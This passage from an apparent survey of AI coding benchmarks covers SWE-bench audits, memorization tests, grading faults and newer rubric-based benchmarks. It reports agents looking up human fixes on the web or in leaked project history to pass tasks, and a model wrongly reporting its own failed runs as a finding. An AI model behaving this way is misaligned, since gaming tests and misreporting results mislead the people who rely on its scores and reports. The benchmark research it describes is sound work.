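Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested whether models had memorized answers. They gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On 245 tasks from other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and pandas, the best result was about 53%. On the Verified tasks whose issue text had no file path or line of code that gave the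 location away, o3 was still right about 70% of the time.

A programmer who knew Django well could also guess many file names, and nearly half of Verified comes from Django. A second experiment addresses this objection better. The researchers deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences (tokens are short pieces of text) that matched the human code. For Claude Opus 4, the share was 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. General familiarity with the projects should have helped about equally with both.

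In a third experiment, the models received only the lines just before a fix, without the issue. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks. Some of these matches may be coincidence, because many of the fixes are only a line or two long. The experiments also can't show how many points memorization adds to a score, since a model that memorized a fix might have been able to work it out anyway.

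### Failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had serious faults, and the table groups these tasks by type of fault.

| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
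|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for behaviour the issue never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

OpenAI illustrates narrow tests with a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user filed an issue asking for Pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers write into their code. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name but the issue doesn't mention. An agent can solve the user's problem without a function of that name and still fail, because the import fails before any checks run.

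The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The reported issue is that a function for solving a certain kind of equation misses zero as a solution. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also dealt with two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem in the issue but failed the tests for the other two.

Removing the 82 faulty tasks from the full 500 leaves 418 sound ones, for a noise ceiling of 83.6%. The best score at the time, 80.9%, was about 14 tasks lower. That gap equals the number of sound tasks left to solve only if the model passed none of the faulty ones. If it had passed 31 of them, the number of almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, it would have solved only about 374 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%, leaving 44 unsolved.

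Later scores far exceeded the ceiling. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in Vals AI's tests, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged faulty. The score alone doesn't show why. The model may have memorized the fixes, or learned enough about these projects to predict what their developers would do. Some of the faults may also have been less serious than the reviewers thought.

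OpenAI tested directly for memorization by having GPT-5 question other models. For each task, GPT-5 received the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to get another model to reveal details of the task. A judge model rated how much the other model revealed, and OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, quoted a comment from an Astropy file word for word.

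In one Django task, the hidden tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue does not name. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1. OpenAI published examples like this one but no count of contaminated tasks, so nobody can correct scores for the effect.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of Verified, or 25 to 50 tasks, was faulty. It based that estimate on a review of 85 issues that none of the top five submissions had solved. OpenAI examined 53 more tasks than that and assigned more reviewers to each. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website.

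### What a score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro means

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. AI agents then inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two figures. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

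The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a broken task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The task description called for one space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark less than five months after making it.

By then the best score on these tasks was 80.3%, or 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model still passed 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents and researcher identified as broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers identified.

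Weak tests explain part of this. In one task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so an agent could ignore the main request and pass. The table shows how many passes remain after subtracting every task whose main fault was a weak test, assuming the model passed all of them.

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
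|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Fewest broken tasks passed at 80.3% | 56 | 105 |
| Broken mainly because of weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passes left to explain | 26 | 36 |

These figures are minimums, and the true ones are probably higher because the model probably failed some sound tasks too. The remaining passes were on tasks where a strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading instruction should have blocked many correct solutions. A model could pass these tasks by guessing well, remembering the human fix or looking it up.

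The share of faulty tasks also depends on what counts as a fault. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89, or 66% in total. It counted environment problems as faults, and also instructions that give away what the tests check. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours. To validate each repair, someone who had not seen the original solution solved the task again from scratch.

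### Fixes that agents looked up

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study by the coding tool company Cursor of how often agents find the human fix instead of working it out. ("Reward hacking" means getting a high score without doing the intended work.) A model read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, without knowing which had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved a known answer. The agent had done so in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, it found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's own history, which the benchmark's environment had included by mistake.

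Some agents seem to have worked out that an answer existed. One task involved a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, but that copy already included the fix. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Cursor then reran the models after deleting each project's history and blocking internet access, except to sites that supply software libraries.

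| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open | SWE-bench Pro, sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.5 lost 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 9.1. The sealed environment also changed the ranking of the 18 configurations that Cursor tested on that benchmark. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from fifteenth to eighth.

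Claude Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks in the open environment and looked up the fix in about 400 of them (63%), but it passed only about 103 fewer tasks in the sealed environment. It could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of the looked-up tasks by itself. The drop may overstate the effect of cheating, because the sealed environment also kept agents from reading ordinary documentation online. But sealing the environment doesn't stop a model from using fixes it memorized in training.

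Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings, since it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative. But the study is more credible because Cursor reported that its own product, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. The exact figures depend on the setup. Instructing a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts at cheating, and the SWE-bench team has since removed later history from its environments.

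### Auditing every task

OpenAI chose tasks that looked suspicious, so its fault rates don't apply to the rest of either benchmark. Applying the 59.4% rate to all 500 Verified tasks would give 297 faulty ones, a figure the audit doesn't support. The selection doesn't affect the count of 82 faulty tasks. Measuring how common strict tests are in general required checking the tasks that agents pass as well.

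*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked all of Verified and the public part of Pro for overspecified tasks. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were given each task's description and hidden tests and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both judged that some would fail. In a trial on 206 tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones.

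The two models flagged 117 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 Pro tasks (35%). One flagged task involves a Django crash that occurred when a web form contained an enormous year. The issue's only requirement is that Django not crash, but the hidden test also requires the exact result "0-0-0". The false-alarm rate on Pro is unknown because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks they knew were sound.

The results confirm that failed tasks are a biased sample. On Verified, the models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved. The top 30 still solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average. Real agents can therefore score above the ceiling found by subtracting the share of faulty tasks from 100%, since that ceiling assumes a solver never guesses an unstated detail correctly.

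Aggarwal and Hu next tried to measure how many correct patches the strict tests had rejected. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested change, and 61% passed. Some would have passed any easier test, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, where 29% of the failed patches then passed. The strict tests had probably rejected many correct patches, but the 61% is an upper limit. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges, so its loosening of the tests partly repeated its earlier judgment that they were too strict.

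If every newly passing patch counted, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. Weak tests, by contrast, inflate scores. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a tool that writes stronger tests, which rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions, a much larger share than Yu and colleagues found. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so a total score can be roughly right even when many individual grades are wrong.

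Datacurve, which built DeepSWE, estimated how often SWE-bench Pro's tests accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from the benchmark, ran ten combinations of model and settings three times on each, and had a model judge whether the patches worked. The tests accepted 8.5% of the patches judged wrong and rejected 24% of those judged correct. At those rates, a system that wrote correct patches 60% of the time would score about 49% (60% × 0.76 + 40% × 0.085).

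If these error rates held for every model, even a perfect system would score only 76%. One model has scored 80.3%, so the rates evidently don't hold for all of them. The strongest models may be better at matching what the tests expect, whether through skill or memory. The estimate also rests on 30 tasks and a single kind of judge. Datacurve reported much lower error rates for DeepSWE, 0.3% and 1.1%, but it has an obvious interest in that comparison.

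### Whether the rankings survive

Faults in a benchmark can change the order of models on a leaderboard as well as their scores, because the faults don't affect every model equally. In Aggarwal and Hu's experiment, counting the newly passing patches would change the rank of 28 of the top 30 submissions, by up to ten places. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) cites another audit in which removing faulty tasks from Verified raised the average score by 9.9% and shifted the rankings.

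Changes in rank after a benchmark audit are less impressive than they look, because the top submissions already had such close scores. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong et al. (2026) removed solutions wrongly marked as passing from SWE-bench results and found that 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs in the ranking swapped places. About as many pairs swapped when they removed the same share of passes at random. The benchmark could reliably separate the top ten agents into at most two groups. The largest gap between neighbours was 1.4 points, but the statistical test needed a gap of about 6.3 points to detect a difference reliably. Dong et al. recommend publishing groups of similar agents instead of exact ranks.

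Replacing a benchmark can affect results more than repairing it. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents after finding that some models had copied fixes from project histories. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. One possible reason is that, in Cursor's results, GPT-5.5 had gained less than Claude Opus 4.8 from an open environment.

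### Publishing the evidence behind a score

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited, and an Anthropic model held the top score each time OpenAI withdrew its support. This is a reason to want outside checks, and the existing ones mostly support OpenAI's findings. Aggarwal and Hu flagged more tasks than OpenAI on both benchmarks, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reported defects in twice as large a share of Pro as OpenAI did.

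Outsiders still can't check OpenAI's audit task by task. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that the company published its conclusions without the labels for individual tasks. This limited the audit's use in *One to More, More to One* (2026), which removed faulty tasks from SWE-bench Pro only when there was published evidence about the specific task. Of the 113 tasks it removed, only one was removed on the basis of OpenAI's audit.

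Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, anyone who publishes a score would also explain how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed. They would list the details that hidden tests require but the instructions leave out, describe their checks for leaked answers, and say how much uncertainty remains. They would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

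The hidden requirements are hard to list without revealing part of the solution. Some tests depend on a name found only in the human solution, such as `get_annotation` in the Pylint task. Ganhotra calls these tests "hidden naming contracts". Telling agents the name makes the test fair, but it also reveals that the developers wrote a separate function to read the types. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* examines this trade-off. SWE-bench Pro's builders supplied such names, but many of its tests were still too strict.

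AI companies already disclose some doubts about benchmarks in footnotes. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 noted evidence of memorization beside its SWE-bench Pro score, and Anthropic said its screens had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Both companies still featured the scores. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one of these, Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not describe the tasks or how it had vetted them.

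## Human judgement of AI-written code

A maintainer may reject a patch even if it passes fair and thorough tests. Tests check what code does when it runs, but maintainers also have to read the code and work with it for years, so they consider whether the patch changes only what it needs to (its scope), whether it follows the project's style and reuses existing code, and whether other people will be able to understand and modify it.

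*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jsonschema, a C++ project. The task is to write a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends messages to standard error, the usual channel for error messages, and then to use it for every warning in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to standard error. The output is the same either way, but if a developer later changes the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. A test of the current output can't catch this flaw, but it counts as a reason to reject the patch in the benchmark.

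### METR's maintainer study

METR had four maintainers review agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks to find out how often maintainers would reject patches that pass the tests. Two of them came from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects are among the benchmark's 12 and supply 95 of its 500 tasks. Models' test scores on the 95 tasks were close to their scores on the full set.

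The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them, including 265 that had passed the hidden tests. They reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they would a real pull request, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. It removed stray debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which helped the agents.

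As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches. They accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them years before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Across all the tasks, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

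The 68% figure shows how much reviewers disagree about good work. Because it comes from only 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. A rate of 55% would shrink the gap to about 16 points but not close it, and a rate of 81% would widen it to about 30.

Minor objections don't explain the gap between the test scores and the maintainers' judgements either. The maintainers rated the human-written gold patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of their objections to those patches were minor. But when METR counted every test-passing patch rated above 80% as a success, the adjusted scores were still about half the test scores.

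The maintainers rejected patches mainly for poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

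METR also converted the results into time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. Both numbers are rough because most of the tasks are short.

The study's main limitation is that agents had only one attempt. Human contributors normally revise their patches after review, and many of the rejected patches might have been merged after a round or two of revision. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also lacked their projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognized some gold patches. The gap was largest for pytest, at 43 points, but only one person reviewed those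 patches. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so the study did not measure the gap for current models.

### How FrontierCode scores a patch

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode by having maintainers write down their standards so that software could apply them to any number of patches. Version 1.0 appeared in June 2026 with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers took part and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, though agents also get the project's general rules on testing and style.

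Lu and colleagues use a different method for each kind of criterion:

| What the criterion covers | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs hidden tests, which a model can adapt to the agent's choice of names |
| Damage to existing code, build and style errors | Runs the project's own commands |
| Quality of the agent's tests | Runs them on the original code, where they should fail |
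| Scope | Checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with a model's help |
| Readability, design and conventions | Has a model review the patch against written instructions |

The maintainer marks a criterion as a blocker if failing it would rule out a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the total weight of the criteria it meets.

Here is how this could work for the `LOG_WARNING()` task, with invented weights and a simplified list of criteria. Patch B makes the same mistake as Claude Opus 4.8.

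| Criterion | Weight | Blocker? | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every warning has the prefix and goes to standard error | 0.4 | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Existing tests still pass | 0.2 | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Long warnings go entirely through the helper | 0.2 | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| New tests fail on the original code | 0.1 | No | Fail | Pass |
| The code is easy to read | 0.1 | No | Pass | Pass |
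| **Score** | | | **0.9** | **0** |

Patch B meets criteria worth 0.8, but it scores zero because it fails the blocker. A benchmark that tested only behaviour would pass both patches. Cognition runs each model five times per task and averages the results. A model that produced Patch A twice and Patch B three times would score 36% and have a pass rate of 40%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in the first results, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 came second on the hardest 50 with 6.3%. Opus 4.8's scores are far below its 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but poor code quality can't explain the whole difference, because the tasks are also harder.

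### Larger changes and more blockers in version 2.0

Version 1.1 scores a run zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution, but allows other internet use, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Version 2.0 followed on 27 October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from 55% more projects than version 1.1, and these tasks include security repairs and performance improvements. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. Some criteria test thoroughness, meaning whether an agent meets requirements it should be able to infer. For instance, if a bug report mentions one faulty piece of code and a similar piece has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

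Every model in Cognition's comparison scored lower on the new version:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
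| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Adding blockers lowers scores even if each one is no harder than before, and longer chains of requests have the same effect in BOBA-Bench. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each blocker would meet all ten 60% of the time, but all 14 only 49% of the time. The new version also separates models better, with 28 points between first and last, compared with 11 on version 1.1.

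In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in the company's comparison, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Partial credit in ExpertCrowd-SWE

When an agent scores zero for failing one blocker, the score doesn't show how much of the work it got right. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with a less strict scoring rule. Toptal, a company that connects clients with freelance experts, recruited engineers to write change requests for codebases they knew well. The final 100 tasks come from 17 engineers and cover 87 open-source projects. The median request is 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

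In this benchmark, a failed blocker caps the score instead of cancelling it. With a cap of 0.6, Patch B would score 0.6. Fourteen tasks also have gates, which are conditions such as leaving the project's existing tests alone. An agent that breaks one scores zero on the task.

Each grader must give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched project and a patch that only adds a comment. Nearly half of the tasks also include control patches that the grader must classify correctly. Of these tasks, 35 have a valid alternative solution that must pass, 30 have a cheat that must fail, such as a patch that handles only the inputs used in the tests, and 42 have a lazy or empty patch that must score low. These checks guard against tests that are too strict or too loose, but only in ways the engineers thought of. Vrdoljak and colleagues have not yet measured how often the graders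 misjudge agents' real patches.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46.5%. Only 26.6% of Opus 5.5's runs and 23.4% of Astra's earned full marks, so most of their patches would still have needed work. Astra was more consistent, earning full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra.

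Caps and gates reduced the scores of about one run in ten and lowered Opus 5.5's overall score by 3.7 points, but they did not change the overall ranking. On one task from Asynq, which manages queues of background jobs, Opus 5.5 scored zero on every run, while the generally weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. The scores may be slightly generous because the team excluded and reran attempts that hit the limits on steps or output, many of which a user would count as failures. The reruns included 27 attempts by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

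### Short requests in Senior SWE-Bench

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, released in June 2026, focuses on how people ask for work. Its website compares a 6,008-character SWE-bench Pro task, which names the functions to write and the files to put them in, with a 639-character chat message that names neither. Bug tasks start from a user's report, and the agent must run the software to find the cause.

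Short requests are harder to grade because agents can choose their own names and structure. Snorkel AI uses a second agent, which follows instructions designed by experts, to write tests that suit each submitted solution. To count as a "tasteful solve", a patch has to pass these tests and the fixed ones, score above 0.5 on a rubric, and meet thresholds for bloat, project practices and taste. All the models used the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.8 led the leaderboard with 24.0%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 with 19.4% and GPT-5.5 with 16.0%. Because a single pass or fail covers all these conditions, a fail doesn't show whether the code didn't work or worked but was clumsy.

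### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Employers apply a similar standard when they decide whether they can use an employee's work. Epoch AI tested models on jobs its staff do regularly and graded the results against the standards it sets for their work. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). These included designing graphics and drafting short research articles, so this is only partly a test of coding.

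The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still call such a result a failed task, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. The remaining 35% of the criteria may also be the hardest to meet. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, the code ran, but it set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then wrongly reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

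Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organization now partly automates that step. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees. Because the test has so few tasks, all from one organization, it is more useful for showing how models fail than for ranking them.

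### Model graders and commercial interests

Writing criteria in advance holds every patch to the same standard, but it doesn't settle disagreements between reviewers. FrontierCode gives zero for the clumsy use of `LOG_WARNING()`, but another maintainer might have accepted it or asked for a small correction. FrontierCode's scores therefore measure agreement with the people who wrote the criteria.

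A model usually applies the written criteria for qualities like readability, and it may misread the code or favour a style like its own. FrontierCode also uses a model to adapt hidden tests to a patch, which could accidentally make the tests too easy. Lu and colleagues had task writers test their own criteria against deliberately bad solutions and against valid ones that differed from the reference. They report an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but describe it in one place as fewer wrong passes and in another as fewer grading errors of all kinds. ExpertCrowd-SWE largely avoids the problems of model judging because model-judged criteria carry only 0.85% of the total weight, but it therefore provides less information about readability.

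Some researchers have models write the criteria too. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent explores the project and writes a list of requirements, each with a weight from 1 to 3, and a model then marks each as met or not. This takes far less human effort than 40 hours of a maintainer's work, but the criteria reflect a model's prediction of what a maintainer wants.

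Cognition has a commercial interest in FrontierCode, since it sells coding agents and ranks its own model, SWE-2, on the benchmark. It also keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks, so outsiders can't check the criteria. Epoch AI labels version 1.1 "Not enough info" and notes that the models ran in different harnesses, including Devin. However, the results Cognition published do not obviously favour it. SWE-2 ranked third of the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0.

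ExpertCrowd-SWE is a partial outside check on FrontierCode 2.0. Toptal has its own reasons to promote expert-written tests, but it used different engineers, tasks and scoring rules, and it published 24 of its tasks. Both benchmarks ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first and GPT-6 Astra second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trailed Opus 5.5 by 26 points on FrontierCode 2.0 and 35 on ExpertCrowd-SWE, although less than one point separated the two models on DeepSWE. Nearly all of ExpertCrowd-SWE's criteria are automatic checks of what the code does, so preferences in a model judge's scoring can't explain the gap on that benchmark.

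## Data-science code and early machine learning experiments, 2022 to 2024

A year after HumanEval, researchers began a separate line of tests that led towards AI research rather than software repair. The first ones covered data science, in which programmers write code to clean and summarize data, draw charts and train predictive models. These programs may be only a few lines long, but they are harder to grade than HumanEval's functions.

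Data-science programs depend on libraries and data. The function `tf.math.reciprocal`, for example, exists only in newer versions of the machine learning library TensorFlow, so a program that uses it can work on one computer and crash on another. A task may also have several correct outputs. Two correct calculations can differ slightly in rounding, a program that draws random numbers produces new ones on every run, and someone who asks for a chart may not mind what colour it is.

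### DS-1000

*DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) turned 451 popular questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, into 1,000 problems covering seven Python libraries. In most of them, a model fills a gap in a short program. Five members of the team spent about 1,200 hours on the work, which included setting a fixed version of every library and writing a suitable check for each problem.

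One problem is to generate random numbers that follow a log-uniform distribution. Correct programs will output different numbers, so the grader compares 10,000 numbers from the model's program with 10,000 from the reference solution. The program passes if the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions, measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, is at most 0.1. For charts, the grader first compares the whole image with the reference image. If they differ, it checks only the features specified in the problem, such as blue grid lines.

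About a fifth of the problems also restrict how the program works. The log-uniform problem forbids `for` and `while` loops, because a loop is much slower than the library's operations on whole lists of numbers.

DS-1000 averages only 1.6 tests per problem, but they caught most mistakes. Lai and colleagues read 2,800 programs that Codex-002, a newer version of Codex, wrote for 70 of the problems. They found that 1.8% of the programs that passed were wrong and 0.5% of those that failed were right.

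Models had probably seen many of the Stack Overflow answers in training. To gauge how much this could matter, the team first tested Codex-002 on 20 exercises from numpy-100, a set whose solutions programmers have copied thousands of times on GitHub. It solved 72.5% of them. Rewording the exercises cut the score to 50.8%, and slightly changing what they asked for cut it to 23.6%. In 36% of the changed cases, the model still gave the old answer. One exercise asks for the position of the 100th element in an array, and the changed version asks for the 99th. Because Python counts from zero, the old solution contains the number 99, so repeating it gives a wrong answer that appears to match the new question.

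The team therefore rewrote more than half of DS-1000. Here is one of the changed problems, with a line of code that would do the main work in each version:

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Table given | Four rows: abc, def, ghi, jkl | The same |
| Result wanted | One row: "abc, def, ghi, jkl" | One row: "jkl, ghi, def, abc" |
| Main step | `", ".join(df["text"])` | `", ".join(df["text"][::-1])` |

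Codex-002 did worse on every kind of rewritten problem than on the originals:

| Kind of rewriting | Problems | Score on the originals | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same solution | 152 | 53.2% | 49.8% |
| New solution, similar difficulty | 235 | 47.2% | 38.2% |
| Deliberately harder | 162 | 46.8% | 21.0% |

The nine-point drop in the second row is far smaller than the 49-point drop on numpy-100. Lai and colleagues suggest that fewer copies of the second row's answers exist online. Some of the drop may not come from memorization, because reversing a list, though trivial for a person, adds a step that a model can get wrong.

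Codex-002 scored 43.3% across all 1,000 problems. Its scores ranged from 30.1% with pandas, a library for working with tables, to 57.0% with Matplotlib, a library for making charts.

### Notebooks and steps that build on each other

DS-1000's problems are independent, but data scientists often work in notebooks, which are documents made up of cells of code, text and results. Each cell can use what earlier cells produced. *Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARCADE, a benchmark built at Google with 1,082 notebook problems that all use pandas.

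One notebook analyses a table of video games. The first request is to split a text column of completion times into numeric columns for the minimum and maximum hours. Later requests are for the year in which the most-played game was added to the list, and then for the number of highly rated games added in each month "in that year". Another is for the average maximum completion time of the Fallout games added in 2021. To answer it, a model has to find the column it needs, which a cell near the top of the notebook has already created.

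The requests average 14 to 18 words, compared with 140 for a DS-1000 problem, because the data scientists who wrote them phrased them as they would for an AI assistant. Short requests are often vague, and in a small sample about 45% did not fully specify the output. For instance, a request to show the time of day and fare for each airline could be answered with several table layouts. Earlier steps in the notebook cleared up about 30% of the vague cases. To allow for the rest, the grader compares outputs loosely instead of requiring an exact match.

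To reduce the chance that models had seen the problems in training, freelancers wrote 660 of them from scratch, using datasets that had appeared on Kaggle since February 2022. Public models did especially poorly on these. But the new problems also needed more steps, averaging 5.8 pandas operations compared with 4.2 in the older ones, so the lower scores don't prove that the models had memorized the older problems.

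### MLAgentBench and the experiment loop

Every ARCADE problem has a reference answer. A machine learning experiment has none, because nobody knows in advance which change to a model will help most. Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, solved this by giving agents a starting program and measuring how much they improved on its results. The first version of their benchmark, MLAgentBench, had 15 tasks, two of which produced no numerical score. The final version has 13:

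| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Well-known datasets | Classify small photographs (CIFAR-10), film reviews (IMDb) and research papers (ogbn-arxiv) |
| Beginners' Kaggle competitions | Predict house prices, and the fate of passengers on an imaginary spaceship |
| Recent Kaggle competitions | Predict the course of Parkinson's disease, identify sea life, grade essays, find aircraft trails in images |
| Current research | Imitate classic algorithms (CLRS), train a language model on about 10 million words (BabyLM) |
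| Faster code | Speed up a language model and an image model |

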